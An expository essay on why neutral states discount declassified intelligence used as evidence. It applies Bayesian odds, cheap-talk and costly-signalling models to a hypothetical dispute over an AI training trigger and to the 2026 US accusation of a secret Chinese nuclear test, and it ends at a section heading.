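# Why rival states discount declassified intelligence presented as evidence

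## What it means for a state to believe or discount released intelligence

Governments secretly gather information about one another through agents, intercepted messages and satellites, and they keep most of it secret. Occasionally a government releases some of it, usually because it wants other states to act. Declassified intelligence is information that a state gathered secretly and then officially released, in whole or in part. When a government uses declassified intelligence as evidence that another state broke a rule, other governments have to decide how much weight to give it.

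Foreign governments have reason to find released intelligence hard to judge. In October 1962 Adlai Stevenson, the US ambassador to the United Nations, showed the organisation aerial photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, presented the Security Council with intelligence on Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. Nilsson (2025) compares the two episodes in *Intelligence and Strategic Communication*, noting that the conclusions Washington drew from its intelligence were correct in the first case and wrong in the second. Foreign governments had to form a view before they knew whether the conclusions were correct.

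Often the accused state denies the charge and many neutral states decline to act on it. Sometimes the explanation is bad faith, but a government can also keep its position because the published release contains too little information to persuade a careful reader. Telling these explanations apart takes some knowledge of how releases come about and a little arithmetic.

### How a secret becomes a public claim

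The American rules on declassification are public and serve as an example here. Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), the official who classified a piece of information, or that official's successor or supervisor, can declassify it. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, can also do so after consulting the head of the agency that produced it. Information that still meets the standard for classification stays classified by default, except in "exceptional cases" where a senior official judges that the public interest in disclosure outweighs the damage. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) adds that the President can declassify documents from any executive agency, and that the intelligence committees of Congress can vote to disclose information, though the President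 then has five days to object.

Officials' main concern about disclosure is the risk to sources and methods, meaning the people, devices and techniques by which a state obtained the intelligence. If a release lets the accused state work out that someone inside a laboratory is talking, that person is in danger and the reporting stops. If it points to a tapped cable, the accused state stops using the cable. The White House order therefore lets agencies keep even 25-year-old records secret if release would reveal a human source or a relationship with a foreign service, or would weaken a method still in use.

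The usual compromise is a tearline, a version of an intelligence report that an agency writes for wider sharing, without the details that would expose its origin. *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), lets agencies leave out, among other things, operational details, restricted material from allied services, and anything that identifies the source. Other agencies may propose wording, but the agency that owns the information must approve it. A tearline must also agree with the report behind it. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) extends this requirement to the stated level of confidence, so a tearline may not present a cautious judgement as a firm one.

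These rules keep the conclusion intact but remove much of its support. A foreign reader may learn that American analysts hold a judgement with high confidence, but not how many sources they had, whether those sources were in a position to know, or whether any of them had a motive to lie. The reader also cannot check that the agencies followed the rule about matching confidence levels without access to the classified original.

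Political officials also help choose which intelligence is released. *Inside the White House Program to Share America's Secrets* (Calabresi, 2024) describes the practice under President Biden. About once a week, White House officials saw intelligence they wanted to make public. The national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, approved roughly two-thirds of their requests, and ODNI then agreed the wording with the agency that had produced the intelligence. In September 2023, it took two days to clear details of a Serbian military build-up near Kosovo. The White House learned to ask for single facts, maps or graphics because agencies resisted releasing whole reports. Sullivan told Calabresi that intelligence professionals made the final decision. Even so, foreign governments will notice that the officials who chose which facts to request had a policy to advance.

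### An example: states A, B and C

The running example below is an invented dispute about artificial intelligence, and it needs a few terms. A training run is the process that produces an AI model, and it takes weeks or months on many chips. A training trigger is a finding, such as a model passing a capability threshold, that states might agree would oblige them to halt or limit training. Whether outsiders can check such a finding depends partly on what the developer publishes. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* explains that other developers can then run and customise the model independently of the company's own service. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*, points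 out that it is a common technique with legitimate uses. US officials object to distillation done covertly and on an industrial scale.

Suppose several states have agreed on a training trigger. State A, the accuser, releases intelligence that a laboratory in state B has crossed it. The laboratory has published nothing, so no outsider can test the model. State C, which is not aligned with either state, must vote on whether to order a halt. Before the release, C thought there was a 20 percent chance that the laboratory had crossed the trigger. This is C's prior, the probability a state gives to a claim before it sees the evidence. C wants to be 75 percent confident before it votes yes.

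A's release reaches three audiences, and they begin from different places.

B, the accused, knows what happened in the laboratory or can find out. It learns almost nothing about that from the release, but it may learn a good deal about A. Washington has deliberately used disclosure this way. In late 2021, after US agencies concluded that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, President Biden sent the CIA director to confront President Putin with a partly declassified version of the findings. An official told Calabresi in an interview that the purpose was to show Moscow it had lost the element of surprise.

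C has only the public text, B's denial, and whatever its own services can collect, which for many states will be little. Its position is similar to that of the Associated Press reporter who, in February 2022, asked a State Department spokesman for evidence that Russia was preparing a propaganda film and heard the claim repeated.

A's allies often see more of its intelligence than the public does. ODNI tells US agencies to prioritize sharing, where appropriate, with NATO members and the Five Eyes (the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). In 2021, European governments received a more detailed briefing on Russia's plans than Moscow did, but it did not settle their doubts. A US intelligence official recalled to Calabresi that they had replied, "You guys always overreact to these things", and then, "Russia's got too much to lose." The first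 remark is about the accuser's record, and so how far its evidence can be trusted, while the second is about how likely an invasion was before considering the American evidence. These two grounds for doubt enter the arithmetic separately.

### Updating in odds

The standard rule for changing one's mind on evidence is Bayes' theorem, and it is easiest to use with odds. A 20 percent chance is odds of 1 to 4: one case in which the claim is true for every four in which it is false. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, a paper by a CIA analyst who took part in tests of the method, gives the rule as

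R = P × L

where P is the odds before the evidence, R the odds after it, and L the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In Zlotnick's illustration an analyst learns that foreign troops have moved to a border. If such a move is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, L is 2, and the odds on war double.

For state C the rule gives the following.

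| Likelihood ratio of A's release | C's odds afterwards | C's confidence | Vote at a 75 percent bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 4 | 20 percent | No |
| 5 | 5 to 4 | 56 percent | No |
| 12 | 3 to 1 | 75 percent | Yes, just |
| 20 | 5 to 1 | 83 percent | Yes |

A ratio of 1 should change nobody's mind, since the evidence was equally likely whether or not the charge is true. A ratio of 5 is respectable evidence, but it only moves C from thinking the charge improbable to thinking it slightly more likely than not, so C still votes no. To reach 75 percent, or odds of 3 to 1, C has to multiply its starting odds by 12.

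The 75 percent threshold is stipulated, but Vars, in *Toward a General Theory of Standards of Proof*, assigns the same figure to "clear and convincing" evidence, a standard of proof in American civil law. If C votes yes only when the odds of a violation are better than 3 to 1, it can be read as treating a halt imposed on an innocent laboratory as three times as bad as a violation that goes unpunished. Real governments rarely name such a number, and they might not agree on one if they tried. In a survey recounted in *Legal Standards by the Numbers*, about a third of judges put proof beyond reasonable doubt at 100 percent, a third at 90 or 95, and a third at 80. A dissenting judge called the attempt to quantify that standard "a search for fool's gold". The figures for C are therefore a way to keep the parts of the problem separate, and a foreign ministry is unlikely to have them in its files.

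### What discounting is

A state discounts released evidence when it treats the evidence as having a likelihood ratio closer to 1 than the accuser says it has. For example, if A presents its release as having a likelihood ratio of 20 and C treats the ratio as 5, C has discounted the release.

A state can refuse to act without discounting the evidence. If C had started at 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19, it could accept A's ratio of 20 in full and still end at about 51 percent, well below its threshold. If it kept the 20 percent prior but wanted 90 percent confidence before ordering a halt, it would need a ratio of 36. In both cases C accepts the accuser's valuation of the evidence and still votes no. An accuser who responds by defending the quality of its intelligence has misread the disagreement, which is about the prior in the first case and the harm of a mistaken halt in the second.

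C may be reasoning correctly when it discounts released intelligence, because accurate evidence can still do little to settle the question. Zlotnick describes an analyst watching a large power threaten a small neighbour. By the time troops move to the border, the analyst already assumes that the large power will either invade or apply every pressure short of invasion. The troop movement fits both, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. C might be in the same position if A's release showed a very large training run at the laboratory in B. This would be strong evidence that the run crossed the threshold if the only alternative were an idle laboratory. But if the serious alternative is a large run that stopped just below the threshold, C would expect to see much the same thing and would learn little.

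C may also doubt that the release depends on the facts at all. Suppose A's ratio of 20 means that a release like this one is certain to appear if the laboratory passed the trigger, and has a 5 percent chance of appearing if it did not. If C sees a 10 percent chance that A would have issued the release whatever the facts, because a source invented the story or A had already decided to make the accusation, then 10 of every 100 cases in which the laboratory is innocent produce the release for that reason. The 5 percent error rate on the other 90 adds 4.5 more. With 14.5 false releases per 100 innocent cases instead of 5, the ratio falls from 20 to about 7. C ends at 63 percent and votes no, although it thinks there is a 90 percent chance that A's process was sound.

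On these assumptions, a doubt of about 3.5 percent lowers the ratio to 12, the minimum C requires, and any greater doubt leaves it too low. Even if A's ordinary error rate were zero, the ratio could not exceed one divided by C's doubt. Once that doubt passes 8.3 percent (one in twelve), no improvement in A's collection would win C's vote unless it also reduced the doubt. This seems to me the main reason not to assume that a state which discounts released intelligence is looking for an excuse.

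C can also make an honest mistake by counting the same doubt twice. If it discounts A's release because the charge seems unlikely, it repeats a doubt already included in its 20 percent prior. The likelihood ratio should depend only on how probable the release is under each hypothesis. Zlotnick observed that analysts' judgment of a report's accuracy depends on what they already think of the hypothesis. In 1962, analysts who thought the Soviet Union would never be so foolish as to put missiles in Cuba found it hard to believe refugees who said they had seen them.

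A government discounts evidence in bad faith if it privately concludes that the evidence has some value but announces that it has none, or if it raises its standard of proof whenever new evidence comes close to meeting it. To outsiders, this can look the same as an honest discount. A fair test is whether the government would respond the same way to a release of equal quality if the accusation suited it. It also helps if the government said beforehand what would change its mind.

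That test is hard to apply because outsiders see a state's public answer but have to guess its private belief. When a White House official said in July 2026 that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had distilled an American model to build its Kimi K3, the Chinese embassy in Washington called the comments "entirely unfounded", according to AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. Outsiders can't tell from that denial alone what officials in Beijing thought had happened, since a state may have reasons to deny a charge it privately believes. C's vote is also weak evidence of its belief. C may vote no when it is 83 percent sure because B buys its exports, or yes when it is 40 percent sure because A guarantees its security.

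## Claims that are free to make, from a party that gains by being believed

State C doubted A's release because A might have issued it whether or not its charge was true. That doubt is reasonable if A gains from a halt to B's training and loses nothing by making a false charge. Economists call such a charge cheap talk, meaning a message that the receiver cannot check and that the sender loses nothing by sending, whether it is true or false.

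*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo 2013), a study of how governments judge their adversaries' intentions, gives the usual case for ignoring cheap talk. States with good or bad intentions could equally well take an action that involves no sacrifice or risk, so an observer cannot tell from it which kind of state it is facing. On this view, C should disregard A's accusation and wait for a costly signal, an act that only an honest accuser could bear the consequences of taking. That advice is too strong, at least in theory, because two parties whose interests differ only somewhat can still tell each other something useful, though in the standard model of cheap talk there is a limit to how much.

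### How much a biased sender can convey

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published that model in 1982, in *Strategic Information Transmission*. A sender knows a fact, and a receiver hears the sender's message about it and then acts. The model suits a question of degree, so suppose for now that everyone accepts that the laboratory in B broke the agreement, but only A knows how badly. Severity runs from 0 to 1, and C considers every value equally likely. C hears A's message and picks a penalty on the same scale.

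C wants the penalty to match the severity, and its loss is the square of the difference. A wants the penalty to exceed the severity by a fixed amount b, the bias, and its loss is the square of the penalty's distance from that higher figure. C knows b.

If b = 0.1 and C believed exact reports, A would report a true severity of 0.4 as 0.5 to get the penalty it wanted. C would expect this and subtract 0.1, so A would then report 0.6. Exact reporting cannot last, because A always gains by exaggerating a little more than C allows for.

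A vaguer vocabulary can survive. Let A say only "minor" or "serious", with a cut at severity a. C answers each word with the average severity it stands for, which is a/2 for "minor" and (1 + a)/2 for "serious". A will use the words honestly if, at the cut itself, it is indifferent between the two penalties. There it wants a + b, so a + b has to lie halfway between them:

a + b = a/2 + 1/4, which gives a = 1/2 − 2b

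With b = 0.1, the cut between "minor" and "serious" falls at a severity of 0.3. C imposes a penalty of 0.15 after "minor" and 0.65 after "serious". At a severity of exactly 0.3, A wants a penalty of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. At 0.2, A wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65. A therefore has no reason to exaggerate, even though it is biased and nobody can check its claim.

With more words, the same condition makes each interval of severity longer than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest interval has length d and there are N of them, their lengths add up to Nd + 2N(N − 1)b, and the total must be 1. Since d has to be positive, N distinct messages are possible only if

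2N(N − 1)b < 1

For b = 0.1, two messages give 0.4, which passes because it is below 1, and three give 1.2, which fails. For b = 0.25, even two messages fail because they give exactly 1, so C believes nothing A says and imposes 0.5 every time.

| Bias b | Most messages A can use credibly | Cut in C's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96 percent |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81 percent |
| 0.1 | 2 | 63 percent |
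| 0.25 | 1 | None |

A moderate bias thus leaves a good deal of information in the message but makes strong words imprecise. At b = 0.1, "serious" covers everything from 0.3 to 1, so C cannot tell a middling breach from the worst possible one. The bias also hurts A. At b = 0.25, A cannot get a penalty above 0.5 even when it has found a breach of 0.9, and it would do better if it could commit to telling the truth.

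These figures are upper limits. If C ignores every message, A has no reason to choose its words with care, so ignoring them is always consistent with rational play. The model also assumes that A knows the truth, which foreign ministries would rarely grant, and that C knows the size of A's bias, which they could never be sure of.

### From a motive to a likelihood ratio

C votes yes or no on a halt, and A's bias affects that vote through a single number, f, the probability that A accuses when the charge is false. If A always accuses when the charge is true, the likelihood ratio of the accusation is 1/f.

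Identically worded accusations can raise C's confidence by different amounts, depending on f. If f is 0.8, the ratio is 1.25, so C's odds rise from 1:4 to 1.25:4 and its confidence from 20 to 24 percent. If f is 0.05, the ratio is 20 and C's confidence rises to 83 percent. C reaches its 75 percent bar only if f is at most 1/12.

If f is 0.8, C would learn much more from A's silence than from an accusation. On these assumptions A always accuses a guilty laboratory, so its silence would prove the laboratory innocent. But C will seldom get to learn this way, because A makes an accusation 84 percent of the time.

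C cannot observe f, so it has to ask what A would do if the laboratory were innocent. If A would benefit from a halt anyway, for instance because its own companies compete with the laboratory, then a free accusation is worth making whether or not the laboratory is dangerous, and f is close to 1. If A benefits from a halt only when the laboratory is dangerous, it gains nothing from a false charge, and f falls to the rate of A's honest mistakes. Fear of what B has built is a strong motive, but it leads A to accuse only when A thinks the charge is true.

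Most governments will have both kinds of motive, and C can allow for that as it did for doubt about A's process. If there is a 30 percent chance that commercial rivalry drives A, and the error rate is otherwise 5 percent, f is 0.335. The ratio is then about 3, and C ends up 43 percent confident in the claim.

A's restraint on other occasions helps C choose these figures. If A had the same interest in accusing B for five years and could have done so freely, but made no charge, it is probably not a state that accuses whatever the facts. C can also look at whether A accuses its friends. In practice, though, accusers often stay silent about true violations to protect their sources. If A accuses only half the time when the charge is true, the ratio is 0.5/f, and an f of 0.05 gives 10 instead of 20.

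Governments may not estimate f so dispassionately. Yarhi-Milo tested rival accounts of how leaders read an adversary against three historical cases, using more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. The cases best fit her own account, in which leaders interpret signals through their existing expectations and theories, and sometimes overlook even costly acts. A ministry that already distrusts Washington may assign a high f to every American charge without asking what Washington gains from that particular charge.

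### When a biased source is worth hearing

Randall Calvert argued in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985) that a decision-maker can sensibly prefer a biased adviser to a neutral one. Advice matters only if it could change the decision. A biased adviser who recommends the option they were biased against may be convincing enough to change it, even when a neutral adviser who is right most of the time never would be.

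Suppose C consults a neutral expert who is right 80 percent of the time. If the expert says the laboratory crossed the trigger, the ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4, and C's estimate that it did rises from 20 to 50 percent. C votes no whichever way the expert reports. Now suppose C instead consults D, an ally of B that strongly prefers to find B innocent. D would concede a violation 40 percent of the time if there was one and 1 percent of the time if there wasn't. If D concedes, the ratio is 40, C's estimate rises to 91 percent, and its vote changes. D is therefore more useful to C than the neutral expert, even though D will concede in only about 9 cases in 100.

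Andrew Kydd's *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) models a related effect among mediators. Two states are in dispute, and neither knows whether the other would fight. A mediator tells one of them that its opponent is resolute and that it should give way. If the mediator cares only about avoiding war, it has reason to say this whether or not it is true, so the listener learns nothing. A mediator who sides with the listener would recommend a concession only if the danger were real, so the listener can believe it. By the same reasoning, a neighbour of B that only wants the quarrel to end has little credibility when it says B is innocent, even if it looks impartial. A close ally of A would be much more credible if it told C the evidence was weak.

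D's concession is a statement against interest, a claim that is more believable because it harms the party making it. The harm pushes f in the ratio towards zero, because D has nothing to gain from a false concession. C must check that the harm is real, because a state might falsely admit that its laboratory had passed a capability threshold to look powerful, or might admit a small breach to stop others looking for a large one.

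Similar reasoning applies when parties with opposed interests agree. If A and D both report a violation, C can multiply their ratios, provided that they reached their conclusions separately. With f at 0.8, A's report contributes 1.25 and D's contributes 40, so nearly all the weight comes from D. If D relied on a tearline that A had sent it, C would be counting part of A's evidence twice. Opponents often agree on only part of a story, such as a measurement but not its cause. C can then accept the measurement without trusting either party on the rest.

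### The charge that China tested a nuclear device in 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had secretly carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as Washington's first direct accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory to the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, but it is not in force, and China and the United States have signed but not ratified it. DiNanno said that China had used decoupling, which means exploding the device in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. He also said that China was preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons of TNT.

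Washington had an obvious reason to want people to believe the accusation. On 30 October 2025 President Trump had announced that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno cited that announcement immediately before describing the alleged Chinese tests. On 11 February the Chinese foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a "fabrication of pretexts" for American testing. The United States had by then published the date of an alleged test but no supporting data.

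Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, released the data on 17 February. He said that the test took place at 09:18 Greenwich Mean Time and registered at about magnitude 2.75. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that the recording came from a seismic station in Kazakhstan, roughly 450 miles from Lop Nur, China's main test site. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that the event was anything but a single explosion. He declined to tell Brumfiel whether the United States had intelligence beyond the seismic readings.

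The station belongs to the International Monitoring System, a network that the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, runs from Vienna. On the day of DiNanno's speech, CTBTO head Robert Floyd said that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged test. Eleven days later, the CTBTO (2026) confirmed that the network had picked up two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 on the day of the alleged test. Floyd explained that the network can identify events consistent with nuclear explosions of about 500 tons of TNT or more. These two were far smaller, and he said that nobody could assess their cause with confidence from this data alone. The two statements are compatible, although many readers must have taken the first as a rebuttal of Washington.

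NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that watches for nuclear tests, also looked at the recording. An explosion pushes rock outward on all sides and mostly produces compressional waves. In an earthquake, rock slips sideways along a fault, which usually produces stronger shear waves. Liang quotes NORSAR's finding that the compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, which can point to an explosion. NORSAR cautioned that natural earthquakes can produce a similar pattern, particularly when the observations come from a single station, and said it could not "confirm or refute" the allegation. Ben Dando, its head of seismology, told Brumfiel that the signal was weak and that a natural event was still possible.

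Commercial satellite images did not help establish whether China had tested. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared pictures of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They noted that China could have tested elsewhere on the large site, or in that tunnel without leaving visible traces. Unremarkable pictures are likely whether China hid a test or did not test at all, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1.

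### Where the readings of the signal part ways

*China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, an August 2026 paper from the German foreign-policy research institute SWP, accepts part of the American case. It urges Germany to seriously consider the possibility that China broke the norm against testing and that June 2020 was not an isolated incident, though it calls the available evidence inconclusive. It takes a firmer view of the seismic signal than NORSAR did.

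| Who | What the station recorded | Where it came from | What caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US State Department | One explosion | The Lop Nur test site | Consistent with a nuclear test |
| CTBTO | Two very small events, 12 seconds apart | Near two published sets of coordinates | Not possible to assess with confidence from this data alone |
| NORSAR | A small signal | The Lop Nur region, with no tight fix | Possibly an explosion, possibly an earthquake |
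| SWP | Two signals, 12 seconds apart | Beneath the test site | Leans towards a nuclear test, then the collapse of the cavity |

SWP's paper treats the double signal as evidence against China. It rules out a natural earthquake or a typical mining blast, and interprets the second signal as the cavity collapsing after a decoupled explosion. But a cavity collapses where the explosion took place, and the CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are about 59 kilometres apart. If those coordinates are accurate, SWP's interpretation is wrong. They may well be inaccurate, since the CTBTO gave no error margins and the signals were very weak. The two events could then share a source, but the same uncertainty makes it hard to place that source beneath the test site. NORSAR's refusal to fix the epicentre fits the published evidence better. Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite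 weapons testing* (2026) also notes that earthquakes can produce closely spaced jolts.

SWP's argument about the size of the explosion has a similar weakness. The State Department put the yield at about 10 tons. Ford (2026) points out in *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* that this figure assumes an explosion packed directly into hard rock. SWP multiplies it by 20 to 40, the usual estimate for decoupling in rock, to get 200 to 400 tons. It then argues that a blast of that size was probably nuclear, because the chemical explosions in permitted weapons experiments are smaller. But the decoupling is itself part of the American accusation. Without it, the signal doesn't require a blast of hundreds of tons, and Christopher Wright, an independent nuclear analyst, told *Science* that a few tons of chemical explosive could have produced it.

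Even if China did decouple the explosion, the multiplier is uncertain. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies that gives a factor of 70 for a test in a salt dome, which would raise an estimate of 10 tons to 700. Kitov (2026) reports in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform cross-correlation* that chemical explosions in tunnel-shaped cavities have shown a factor of only 5 to 10, which would give 50 to 100 tons. Rodgers and Bermudez consider Lop Nur suitable for decoupling because it lies in a salt lake, but Liang notes that China's earlier tests there were in granite or other rock. Kitov adds that in hard rock the vaporised material may seep to the surface through cracks and reveal the test. US officials have not disclosed whether their aircraft detected any such traces.

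Kitov also searched the monitoring network's records for events that its routine processing had missed. He compared the shapes of new signals with recordings of past events in the same area, which can reveal weaker events than searching only for bursts of energy. For 21 to 23 June 2020, he found 30 candidate events in a region of roughly 580,000 square kilometres around Lop Nur, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 fell between 06:00 and 15:00, which he took as a hint that most came from open-pit mining and other industry. Analysts have not reviewed these automatic detections. News reports gave Kitov the date but left the time unclear, and he does not assess the 09:18 signal. His results do indicate that small seismic events are common in the region and that 09:18 falls in the busiest part of the day.

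SWP's paper also counts China's conduct since February against it, arguing that if Beijing does not respond transparently, there would be strong grounds for concluding that the event was a secret test. This follows only if China would have responded transparently had it not tested. Yet China declined an invitation from the Biden administration to observe activities at the American test site in Nevada, and Ford quotes a 2020 US report that accuses China of frequently blocking data from monitoring stations on its territory. A government that is generally secretive about its test site would probably say little now whether or not it had tested, so its silence is weak evidence either way.

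### Whether a suspect motive cancels the data

Beijing could be right that American officials want a pretext to resume testing, and China could still have tested, since a real Chinese test would also serve as a pretext. The motive makes a false accusation more likely, which raises f, but it does not contradict the seismic record.

C can use Beijing's argument about motive without trusting Beijing, because the argument rests on public facts, chiefly Trump's order and the way DiNanno led up to his charge. The bare denial is worth much less, since China would have denied the accusation whether or not it was true. The motive is also less clear-cut than the foreign ministry implied. SWP's paper and Rodgers and Bermudez both argue that the United States would lose from a general return to testing. It has conducted 1,054 tests to China's 45, by most counts, so China has more to learn from each new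 one. Some American officials want to resume testing, but the officials who assessed the signal did not necessarily share that aim.

The charge came more than five years after the event and about three months after Trump's order, which fits the pretext theory, but Rodgers and Bermudez offer another possible explanation for the timing. Between 2021 and 2023, the US nuclear agency set off conventional explosives to learn how to recognise small, concealed nuclear tests, and the results may have allowed analysts to read the 2020 data with more confidence. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026) reports another such underground experiment on 30 September.

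Ford, who once held DiNanno's post, finds the accusation "highly credible", partly because American concern is old. He cites a 2019 warning from the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency and a State Department report that officials drafted before 22 June 2020. This is good evidence that nobody invented the suspicion in 2026, but it does less to rule out a motive for making the accusation. Ford recalls recommending small American tests to his superiors at about the same time, and the White House considered a return to testing during Trump's first term. SWP's partial acceptance is slightly stronger evidence than Ford's endorsement, because its author opposes American testing and recognises that the allegations might give Washington a legal justification for it.

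C can account for the accuser's motive by judging each part of the accusation separately. A small seismic event almost certainly occurred at 09:18. The CTBTO depends on money from China and Russia as well as from Western states, and its first statement had seemed to undercut Washington, so it had no evident reason to invent a signal that helped the American case. NORSAR also found the signal independently. Seismologists can study the recording to judge whether the event was an explosion without relying on the State Department. Only the claim that the explosion was nuclear depends heavily on the US government's word, so C should apply f to that claim.

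Suppose C gave a 20 percent chance to a Chinese test on that day, and judges the recorded signal three times as likely with a test as without one. The recording alone raises C's estimate to 43 percent. If C then sets f at 0.8 for Washington's assurance that the explosion was nuclear, its estimate rises to 48 percent. A government that dismissed the matter because of the American motive would stay at 20 percent. C's caution would still keep it below a 75 percent bar, but it would have reason to ask both capitals for more evidence.

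The motive can weaken the physical evidence in one way, by affecting what the accuser chooses to show. Suppose a suspicious-looking signal turns up near Lop Nur by chance on one day in a hundred, and a real test always produces one. If secret intelligence first pointed to 22 June and analysts then found a signal on that date, the signal is 100 times as likely if China tested as if it didn't. If they instead searched a year of records for anything suspicious, they had a 97 percent chance of finding something even if China never tested, so the ratio falls to about 1. The recording is the same in both cases. An accuser with a strong motive is more likely to go searching, so C should ask whether the date or the signal came first.

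Washington has not answered publicly. DiNanno named the date 11 days before Yeaw presented the signal, but the recording had existed since 2020, so the order of the speeches does not settle the question. Ford argues that the officials must have had other intelligence, since they spoke of several tests and of planned yields that no seismograph could reveal. He is probably right, but that intelligence may not have concerned 22 June.

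China may have better data. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told Science that the China Earthquake Administration runs a large network of seismometers, mostly closed to outsiders, and that Chinese seismologists surely have relevant recordings. If Beijing released them, it would be an interested party, as Washington was in February. But C could compare the Chinese recordings with the one from Kazakhstan, which neither government controls.

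## When the cost of a disclosure makes it believable

An accusation may barely change C's view if it comes from an interested party that loses nothing by making it. A could try to be more convincing by making a sacrifice, such as revealing how it learned what happened in the laboratory. Whether the sacrifice should persuade C depends on how much a lying A would have lost by doing the same.

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out the condition for an employer who cannot tell strong applicants from weak ones. Weak applicants are worth 1 to the firm and strong applicants 2. Applicants can buy education, which does not improve their work in the model. An amount y costs a weak applicant y and a strong applicant y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a set amount y* of education and 1 to everyone else.

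Strong applicants will buy the education and weak ones will not if

2 − y*/2 > 1 and 2 − y* < 1

Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2. If y* is 1.5, a weak applicant who got the education would be left with 0.5, less than the 1 they would have without it. A strong applicant would be left with 1.25. The employer can therefore rely on the qualification even though the education taught nobody anything useful.

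If education cost both groups the same, the qualification would be worthless as a signal, because everyone would buy it at a y* of 0.5 and nobody would at 1.5. For the signal to work in this example, education has to cost more for the applicant with less to offer. Yoder (2026) makes the same point about states in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, where a credible signal must be costly to a dishonest sender, but not necessarily to an honest one.

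### Paying in advance and paying if wrong

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for a leader to attach a cost to a message. A leader sinks costs by spending money at the outset that cannot be recovered, for example on mobilising troops. A leader ties hands by arranging to suffer later if the message proves empty, as when voters would punish a leader for backing down from a threat. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, objected that mobilisation both sinks costs and ties hands, because it costs money and raises the chance of winning. He found that bluffing then becomes possible.

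*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) added two more kinds of cost. Installment costs fall due in the future whatever happens, like the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs are paid now, but the sender can recover them by keeping its word. Quek told 1,707 American adults about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory, and set the cost of the threat at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. For three of the four kinds, a cost of 10 made the threat more credible than no cost, but a cost of 2 did not. Only reducible costs made it more credible at the lower level. Adults judging an invented threat may react differently from a foreign ministry reading a tearline, but the result suggests that audiences may ignore small costs.

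The experiments and Fearon's model both concern a sender's resolve, which the sender knows. An accusation concerns someone else's conduct, so A can be sincere and still be wrong. A costly act can show that A believes its accusation, but not how good A's analysts are. With a 30 percent chance that commercial rivalry drove A and an honest error rate of 5 percent, C was 43 percent confident in an accusation that cost A nothing. A costly act that ruled out every insincere accuser would raise C's confidence to 83 percent. If A's honest error rate were 10 percent, the same act would raise it only to 71 percent, and C would still vote no.

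### Whether losing a source proves sincerity

The sacrifice people usually have in mind is the loss of a source. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, writing for Good Authority about American accusations against Russia and Iran in 2019, point out that a release detailed enough to persuade may also give the source away. A government's willingness to accept that loss can make its claim more believable, but it doesn't prove that the claim is true.

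Spence's condition implies the opposite. Suppose being believed is worth 10 to A and the source is worth 6. An honest A that gives up the source gains 4 overall, while a fabricator, which has no source to lose, gains 10. If the source were worth 12, the honest A would keep quiet and the fabricator would still speak. Because only honest accusers sacrifice a source, the more valuable real sources are, the larger the share of releases that will come from fabricators.

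The exception is a lying A that has a real source, since it might sacrifice an informant to support a false account of what the informant said. Honest and dishonest accusers would then both lose 6, and C could use the loss to tell them apart only if they stood to gain different amounts. If stopping a dangerous laboratory is worth 10 to A and stopping a harmless competitor is worth 4, A would give up the source for a true charge but not for a false one. A lost source can therefore be evidence for the charge, but only if C knows roughly what A wants and is sure that A has lost something.

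C can seldom be sure of that, because it cannot tell whether the source existed, whether A had others as good, or whether B had already found it. B can judge the loss better, since it can search for the tapped cable, but B already knows what its laboratory did.

Releases that sacrifice sources do sometimes persuade people, I suspect because they tend to contain more detail. Suppose A publishes a fact about the training run that C can check for itself. The fact is certain to be right if the charge is true, and would be right one time in 15 if A had invented the charge. If C confirms the fact, the likelihood ratio is 15 and C's confidence in the charge rises from 20 to 79 percent. C should reach that figure whether A lost its best informant by publishing the fact or got it from a trade newspaper.

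A release can also do great damage while providing almost no information. If A announced only that a member of the laboratory's staff had reported the breach, B might identify and jail that person, and C would still have nothing to check.

### A penalty for being caught
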